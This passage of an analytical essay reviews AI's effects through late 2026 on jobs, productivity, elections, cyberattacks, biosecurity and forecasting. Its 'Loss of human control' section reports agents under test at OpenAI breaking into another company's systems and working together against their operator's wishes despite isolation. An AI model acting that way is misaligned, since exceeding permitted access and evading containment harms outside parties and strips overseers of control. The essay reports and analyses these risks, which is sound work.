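The effects are still small partly because most American businesses don't use AI. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0 percent were using it in late 2026, according to the Census Bureau's survey, though the share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Businesses expected the overall figure to reach 28.2 percent within six months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of them would be using AI in about four years. Their forecast may be too low, since the current figure is 2.3 points higher than they had predicted six months earlier.

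The survey counts any business that uses AI in any function, so a dentist who drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that uses AI to settle most of its claims. It also counts a business with five staff the same as one with 500, and large businesses are more likely to use AI. The share of businesses using AI is therefore a poor guide to the share of work affected. Goldman found that industries with higher adoption have had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. But those industries are the ones that over-hired in the pandemic, so this evidence has the same weakness as the exposure studies.

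US productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, has grown by about 2.8 percent a year since 2023, according to a calculation by the economist Jason Furman that Particle.news reports. From 2007 to 2019 it grew by only about 1.5 percent a year. The difference adds up to roughly 4 percent over three years, and it is an open question how much of that could have come from AI.

Suppose a quarter of all workers used AI and saved 5 percent of their time, which they spent on equally useful work. Output per hour would rise by 1.25 percent, about a third of the extra growth. To explain all of it, half of all workers would have had to save 8 percent of their time, which seems too much for this period. In late 2024, only 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day even in the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, and these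 workers were in occupations chosen because AI suits them.

Even a third of the extra growth would mean that AI had already added about twice as much to productivity in three years as Acemoglu expected in ten. But the calculation rests on guesses about use and time saved, and productivity figures are often revised. Growth had also picked up by 2023, before many firms were using AI, so something else must have contributed. Heavy investment may have helped, as may people moving to more productive jobs after the pandemic.

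Firms may get larger gains later, as factories did with electricity. Humlum and Vestergaard think the Danish workplaces they studied were still paying for training and reorganisation. They cite a survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, which likewise found that generative AI was widespread but that managers had noticed little effect on employment or productivity. Spending on AI is far ahead of any visible return, with companies worldwide investing more than $1 trillion in it in 2026, according to Goldman's figures.

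### What the next two years could show

If AI is taking over office work starting with the most junior jobs, job losses should spread to older workers, beginning with those aged 26 to 30. Employment for that age group in the most exposed occupations has already fallen 5 points behind the least exposed in one version of the ADP sample and 7 points behind in another, though only the larger figure is statistically significant. By the end of 2028 that gap should be unmistakable, and experienced staff should be losing their jobs more often in exposed occupations than elsewhere. The shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds would reach about 28 percent by mid-2028 if it kept growing at the past year's pace.

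If interest rates, over-hiring or pandemic schooling caused most of the shortfall, it should shrink as those influences fade, even while firms use more AI. A recovery in hiring of young programmers and customer-service staff would be strong evidence of this. A general recession would make both patterns harder to see, because employers usually cut junior hiring first whatever the cause. Researchers would then have to compare jobs exposed to AI with jobs that aren't, rather than rely on the total number of young people out of work.

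Repeating the Danish study with records from 2026 and 2027 would help more than another survey of occupations exposed to AI. If firms that use agents heavily have stopped recruiting beginners while similar firms that use them less have not, AI becomes by far the most likely explanation. Output data would also help distinguish the effect of AI from weak demand. If AI is replacing junior staff, firms can produce as much as before with fewer people, so output per hour in exposed industries should rise as hiring falls. If customers are buying less, output and hiring should fall together.

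Amodei's unemployment forecast has the clearest deadline. To reach even 10 percent by the end of 2030, unemployment would have to rise by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year. If it rose steadily, it would be about 7 percent at the end of 2028. If it is still close to 4 percent then, it would have to rise at least as fast as it did after the 2008 financial crisis for the forecast to come true.

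## What has happened to the feared misuse and loss of control

The other four feared disruptions have no equivalent of the monthly employment figures. The evidence about them comes from past elections, records of software flaws, experiments, and incidents that companies or outside investigators have disclosed. People who misuse AI usually try to hide it, so finding no disruption is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for employment.

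### Political deception in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as "the most severe short-term risk" in the world and warned that AI was making it worse, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video, usually of a real person. That month, American voters received phone calls in a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice. The calls became famous partly because nobody repeated them. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician in New Orleans made the audio in 20 minutes for $1.

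Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to affect the economy slowly, had also predicted that it would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". After the elections, they reviewed 78 political uses of AI around the world that WIRED had recorded, noting the purpose of each and estimating the cost of making something similar without AI. Half were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, according to the summary Schneier quotes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*.

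Other counts from 2024 are also low. The News Literacy Project collected more than 1,000 falsehoods about the US presidential election and found that only 6 percent involved AI (Gizmodo, *Deepfakes had little impact on 2024 elections because they aren't very good*). The Alan Turing Institute found just 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during that year's European elections (VICE, *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election?*). Most people who saw them already agreed with the message.

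These counts include only what somebody recognised as AI, and a paragraph of AI-written text is harder to spot than a crude picture of Kamala Harris in front of Soviet flags. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes the available evidence as "glimpses", though these showed little sign of widespread deception. US intelligence agencies, which can see more, found no evidence that any foreign country had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to anonymous sources who knew of the classified assessment (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*).

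The closest thing to a counterexample is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024. The court mentioned undisclosed use of AI in the campaign, but the evidence officials published mostly concerned undeclared spending and coordinated promotion of one candidate on TikTok. The suspected manipulation was serious, but the case is weak evidence that AI deceived voters.

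AI may also do harm without fooling anyone about a particular fact. In Indonesia, the Golkar party published a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Viewers knew that Suharto was dead. NPR (2024) quotes one observer of the year's elections who thought that AI had polluted the information people rely on so much that some "just started to give up". That is plausible, but none of the 2024 counts measured this effect.

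### The 2026 midterms

Two years later the tools were much better and campaigns used them far more. A month before the US midterm elections, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) renewed the warning. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated ads by May. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By mid-October it had found 220, with more than $137 million spent, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports. The project identifies the ads from disclaimers, news reports and visual signs of AI, so it certainly misses some.

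Many of these ads were jokes or exaggerations. One candidate for mayor of Los Angeles appeared as Batman, and a candidate for governor of California fought as a gladiator. Others were nastier. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards with slogans celebrating terrorism.

*Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) reports that Republican groups were behind about 80 percent of the AI ads. Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas for the Democrats. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

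These results show that AI ads don't reliably win elections, but the ads could still have a small effect. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, and the Republicans might have lost by more. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to run an AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary ad in others, then compare the votes.

Foreign governments used AI too. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation by the next morning.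 The chatbots had picked up the story before any reliable source published a rebuttal. Specialists worry that people may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post.

In the same month, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. Some of the outlets published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

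Deceptive political AI is common, but the feared disruption has not appeared. No investigator has shown that AI deception changed the result of a national vote or left a large part of the public with a lasting false belief. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and less trust. Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reports a related worry that voters will dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Researchers could test this by showing people real footage every year and recording how many call it fake.

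### Whether supply or demand limits misinformation

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the quiet year of 2024 by arguing that misinformation depends more on demand than on supply. People share a false story because it supports their side or annoys the other side, and there were already more false stories than anyone had time to read. Making false stories easier to produce increases their number without making people believe them much more. Schneier likewise thinks that people share political content largely as a social signal.

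Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive either of two major falsehoods in the last weeks of the 2024 US campaign. The false claims that immigrants were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief did not need a convincing fake to spread.

But influence operations may have goals other than persuading people. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about their study of 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The stories accused him of corrupt luxury purchases and contained words that almost nobody had used about him before, such as "Cartier", so Warren and Linvill could count how many posts on X about Zelenskyy contained the new word before and after each story appeared. On average, a story accounted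 for about 8 percent of all posts about him in the week after it came out.

If one post in twelve about a wartime leader repeats an enemy's topic, the enemy has had some success, even if readers' opinions stay the same. Linvill suggests that politicians may react to what they think the public believes. But the method can't distinguish people who believe the story from people who mock it, because both would use the word "Cartier". The study also measured the whole operation, including its paid influencers, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

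### Persuasion by conversation

The demand argument is mainly about fakes that people see in passing. A chatbot can ask what a voter cares about, answer objections and keep talking for ten minutes, in a conversation the voter may have started. If these conversations change voters' minds, evidence about deepfakes from 2024 is a poor guide to their effect.

Two large experiments from 2025 suggest that it does. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in three countries to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models, some of which they had trained or instructed to be as persuasive as possible.

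| Conversation | Whose views | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| US, chatbot for Kamala Harris | Likely Trump voters | 3.9 |
| US, chatbot for Donald Trump | Likely Harris voters | 1.5 |
| Canada and Poland | Opponents of the chatbot's candidate | About 10 |
| Britain, most persuasive set-up | Everyone | About 16 |
| Britain, most persuasive set-up | People who disagreed at first | About 26 |

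The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier US elections. The British figures are for opinions on issues, which people change more easily than their opinions of a famous candidate. Roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. The chatbots persuaded mostly by offering a lot of facts and evidence, and the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

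These effects are large for politics, but the researchers paid people to have the conversations. Few voters would choose to spend ten minutes with a rival party's chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey which found that only 8 percent of US adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts rather than advice on how to vote. Competing campaigns would also use chatbots against each other, as they do with advertising.

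The danger would be greater if a popular chatbot secretly favoured one side. Suppose 8 percent of voters ask it about a race and it switches the votes of three in every 100 of them. That would move 0.24 percent of all votes and change the margin by about half a percentage point. In 2024 Trump won Pennsylvania, the decisive state, by about 1.7 points, so the chatbot would not have changed the result. But in another survey, described by Xinhua, 40 percent of voters had already received election details from an AI summary at the top of a search page. If those summaries were as persuasive as a conversation, they would change the margin by 2.4 points, though they are probably much less persuasive.

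So far, ordinary errors are a better-documented problem than secret bias. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were 92 to 95 percent accurate, and that accuracy was lower in Spanish. If errors were independent, a voter who asked five such questions would have a 23 to 34 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A wrong answer could keep someone from voting, but these errors would affect both parties' supporters.

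### Cyberattacks

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyberattacks within two years. A stronger warning came in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

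An AI company has a commercial interest in describing its product as dangerously powerful, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to turn known flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. The restriction gave less time than that seven-month lead might suggest. In June, two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

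The number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, the same share as before.

A steady share of 1.4 percent still means more exploited flaws when the total grows. The 2025 total was below 50,000, so attackers would have exploited fewer than 700 of those flaws. For 2026 the figure would be at least 1,400. This year's share may also rise, because attackers haven't had much time to exploit the most recently recorded flaws. But the total counts all flaws equally, and one flaw in software that every hospital uses matters more than two minor ones in obscure programs.

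Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody repairs it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Smaller projects have more trouble keeping up. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of these flaws had a recorded fix. VulnCheck is critical of the programme, and some repairs may be finished but not yet listed. Still, many maintainers are volunteers, and an AI system can report flaws much faster than a volunteer can check them.

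A fix also protects only those who install it. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what was wrong, then attack organisations that haven't updated. If AI shortens that work from weeks to hours, a hospital that updates its systems once a month is in more danger, even though the software's maker did everything right.

The British prediction was probably right about the direction of change, at least in the number of exploited flaws. The severe disruption is either delayed or absent. Nobody has publicly attributed a long failure of hospitals, electricity or payments to an attack that the attackers could not have carried out without AI. Defenders had early access to the strongest model, which may be part of the reason.

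### Biological misuse

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack. That would have allowed many more people to attempt one. The three years ended in July 2026. No such attack is publicly known, but Amodei's warning was about what AI could do, and the absence of attacks doesn't show whether it can supply that knowledge.

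Controlled trials comparing novices allowed to use AI with novices limited to the internet are more informative. Two appeared in February 2026, with very different results.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a physical laboratory on a series of tasks chosen to represent a harder piece of biological work. Of those with access to AI, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference of one person.

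Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to about 13 percent. People with AI found it easier to get started and got further through the work, which suggests a smaller benefit. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

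The second trial used only computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy on written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds on programming tasks. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

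The two results are compatible because AI can give a novice expert answers without giving them practical laboratory skill. Amodei therefore seems to have expected "all" the missing pieces too early, at least with the models of mid-2025, though he may have been right about written knowledge. Both trials are also out of date. Newer models can interpret photographs, keep track of a long project and give more reliable instructions, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the models on sale in late 2026.

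Trials of novices also provide little evidence about people who already have some training. A biology graduate who needs help with one difficult step could gain more from AI than a novice who needs help with every step, and would already be more dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have added stronger safeguards since 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. If the safeguards work, another year will pass without an attack, which some people will take as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary (the preparedness paradox).

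### Loss of human control

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date, so years without a catastrophe cannot prove it wrong.

In the summer of 2026, there were incidents at OpenAI in which agents under test broke into another company's systems. The incidents showed that large numbers of agents can work together against their operator's wishes without anyone telling them to, and that a leading developer's efforts to isolate its agents can fail. OpenAI regained control, so the feared disruption has not happened, although its early stages have.

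It is much harder to say how likely the later stages are. A system that people managed to stop is evidence both that such systems arise and that people can stop them. The balance depends on how the number of incidents changes as agents become more capable and more common. If developers halve the share of runs that go seriously wrong but carry out eight times as many runs, there will be four times as many incidents. Companies could publish the number of runs and serious incidents every quarter, as airlines and regulators do for flights and accidents, so that outsiders could see whether safety was improving faster than use was growing.

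### Disruptions that few people warned about

AI disrupted some institutions that hardly appeared in the prominent warnings, while researchers were watching for fake videos and dangerous biology. One was arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

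arXiv relied on the effort of writing a paper to keep out people with little to report. AI has removed most of that effort, but moderators still have to look at what arrives. Volunteers who maintain software face the same imbalance when they receive thousands of AI-generated reports of flaws. Some of the growth in arXiv papers surely reflects real discoveries, and doubling the number of papers would be welcome if they were all good.

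Campaigns have begun trying to influence what chatbots tell voters about their candidates, a change that has little to do with deepfakes. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has a tool that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. Xinhua reports that its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now". This is not necessarily deceptive, but a voter who asks a chatbot for a neutral summary may receive one that a campaign has helped to shape.

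The hobbyist site decomp.dev was a much smaller institution, whose members rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs. This could take a team of volunteers several years. AI agents are very good at it because a computer can check whether the rebuilt game matches the original, and by October 2026 people were using them to do the work far faster. On 15 October the site announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

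The volunteers had wanted a difficult project to work on together, as well as the source code. No employment survey would record the loss of that project, since nobody was paid, and people who only wanted the code are better off. Other groups may lose their projects in the same way wherever the result is easy to check. Any office that has to read whatever the public sends it, such as a small-claims court or a research funder, could end up with arXiv's problem.

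## Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Hardly anyone predicted that AI would overload arXiv, and forecasters still disagree by decades about the timing of much larger changes. In spring 2026, a large expert panel's median forecast was that AGI would be widely recognised in about 2050, if that happens this century. In November, a smaller group forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

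### Current forecasts

The panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The AGI forecast comes from the eighth survey, or wave, summarised in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

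The smaller group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it alone than keep the best human researchers working without AI. The second, later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

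*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 69 leading economists.

| Who | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
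| The same researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Economists (Forecasting Research Institute) | October 2025 to February 2026 | The world in 2030 best matches a "rapid progress" scenario | 14% |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
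| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |

The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80 percent chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it does not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

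The panel's forecast covers recognition as well as capability, because the event in the question is more than half the panel agreeing that a system meets its definition. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also beat the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. A system might meet this standard in 2035 but not convince the panel until 2040, since nobody could quickly test it in all those occupations. Even so, a majority of one panel would be easier to convince than rival companies and governments.

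### Where the gap comes from

Forecasts can shift by decades depending on the definition used. The AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task is 69 years earlier than their median date for the automation of every job, although such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues note that the later date requires companies to put the machines to work, and that different wordings of one definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

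Superforecasters' answers also vary with the question. In a 2022 tournament, their median date for "advanced AI", which had to pass four specific tests, was 2060. When asked afterwards about AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, they gave it a 13 percent chance by 2070. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, also found that only 26 percent of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50 percent or more, while 38 percent agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

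Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more capable than LEAP's AGI, yet it expects this about 22 years sooner than LEAP expects AGI. LEAP's extra conditions on price, sale and agreement might account for five of those years.

The survey's date matters too. LEAP's eighth wave closed four months before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem and six months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. Opinions can move quickly after such news. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years. Six months of movement at that rate would bring the panel's median forward by six or seven years and still leave roughly ten years of the gap, although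 both adjustments are guesses.

Experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for AGI. In 2022 the experts' median date for advanced AI was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters', but in 2026 the superforecasters' date for AGI was three years earlier. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. But the AI Futures Project is a handful of people who work on this subject because they think AI may soon become extremely powerful, so a survey of such people would probably give early dates.

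Forecasters still disagree, even within the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 three of its members used the same model to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They differed far more about how late it could happen. Kokotajlo gave a one-in-ten chance that it would happen after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would happen after October 2070.

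### How the AI Futures Project extrapolates

In August the group's simplest method was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtract 1 from the speedup, so that zero means no help, and assume that the result doubles at regular intervals. If U is the present speedup and R is the speedup at which a company would give up its programmers first, then:

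months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(R − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that the present speedup is 2, that the required speedup is 20, and that the amount by which the speedup exceeds 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the speedup would reach 20 in May 2028. Doubling the required speedup to 40 would add only five months. The present speedup affects the date more, and estimates of it vary widely. A present speedup of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in April, would move the date to September 2027, while 1.1, which is within the range of METR's trials with developers, would move it to October 2029. METR thinks its figures are too low, and Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speedup.

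The November forecast started from the 1.7-fold speedup implied by METR's report on Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. The group used the same model, which simulates many possible futures, and discarded those that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the group also required futures to have a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one based on staff reports gave mid-2028.

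Most of these methods depend on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Filtering is also a fragile way to repair a model, because when so few simulated futures match reality, the answer depends on the model's most extreme assumptions, which the group had little reason to test carefully. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. In the median future that survived the filter, AI in September 2026 already chose experiments as well as a typical researcher. In Epoch's trials, public models were still poor at that sort of judgement, though Anthropic's internal models may be better.

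Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but makes several objections to the forecast. The most important is that METR studied only AI research, so its report doesn't address how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. Getting there might require data about medicine or management that programming can't supply, however clever it is. The report therefore gives no reason for someone who already expected progress to stall at that step to change their mind.

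Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that staff report. By his calculation, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of them than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of their team to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But that estimate excludes what researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, itself a capable model, so the true speedup is probably between 1.3 and seven times.

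Tadepalli also objects that Google DeepMind, which many people had stopped counting as a leading laboratory, has caught up on public tests with its latest models. If better internal models were giving OpenAI and Anthropic a growing advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that a gap between the laboratories' internal models may remain.

### How much forecasters expect AI to matter

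LEAP also asks about AI's importance by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In spring 2026 experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8, a 24 percent chance of reaching level 9 and an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and the public expected less. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

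Levels 9 and 10 roughly match the definition of transformative AI, so the experts gave it about a 35 percent chance of arriving by 2040. But their median forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance that, by 2039, most of the panel will accept that AGI exists. Anyone who held both views would have to see at least a 15 percent chance that AI transforms society without most of the panel having accepted that AGI exists.

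Forecasts of economic growth are more modest. In LEAP's tenth wave, from June to July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median forecast also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent.

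The economists expected even less, with a median forecast of 3.5 percent US growth in 2050 under rapid progress, against 2.5 percent without any assumption about AI. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives their forecast under slow progress as 2 percent. Yet in the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can run companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do almost any household or factory job faster than people. The economists expected such a modest effect partly because of slow adoption, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. They did expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050 in this scenario, with AI causing about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs.

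In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would exist. Different beliefs about what AI would be able to do in 2030 accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variation, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

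A few forecasters expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog by one of the superforecasters, predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with twice as large at 3.5 percent.

### The criticism of the three scenarios

LEAP's first wave also included a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI would complete about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected stagnation had no option for it and had to choose "slow". The choice of scenarios may also have made rapid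 progress seem more normal.

A co-author of the survey replied that respondents only had to choose the best-matching scenario, and that some of them thought the slow one had already happened. Events have since supported both sides. The 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks passed eight hours in early 2026, but household robots that can load a dishwasher are still rare.

The institute also misreported the answers. It had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. An expected share is different from a probability. Someone who is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 30, and so does someone whose best guess is 30 percent. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55 percent of the vote might give that candidate a 90 percent chance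 of winning. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk from computerisation, meaning a probability above 70 percent that a job could technically be automated, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to 702. This is the most famous forecast about AI and jobs, and it is often misquoted as a prediction of how many jobs would disappear. More Americans have jobs now than in 2013, which refutes the misquoted version, but the two decades Frey and Osborne suggested for their own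 forecast run until 2033.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. AI now matches specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists, who also have to combine findings, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

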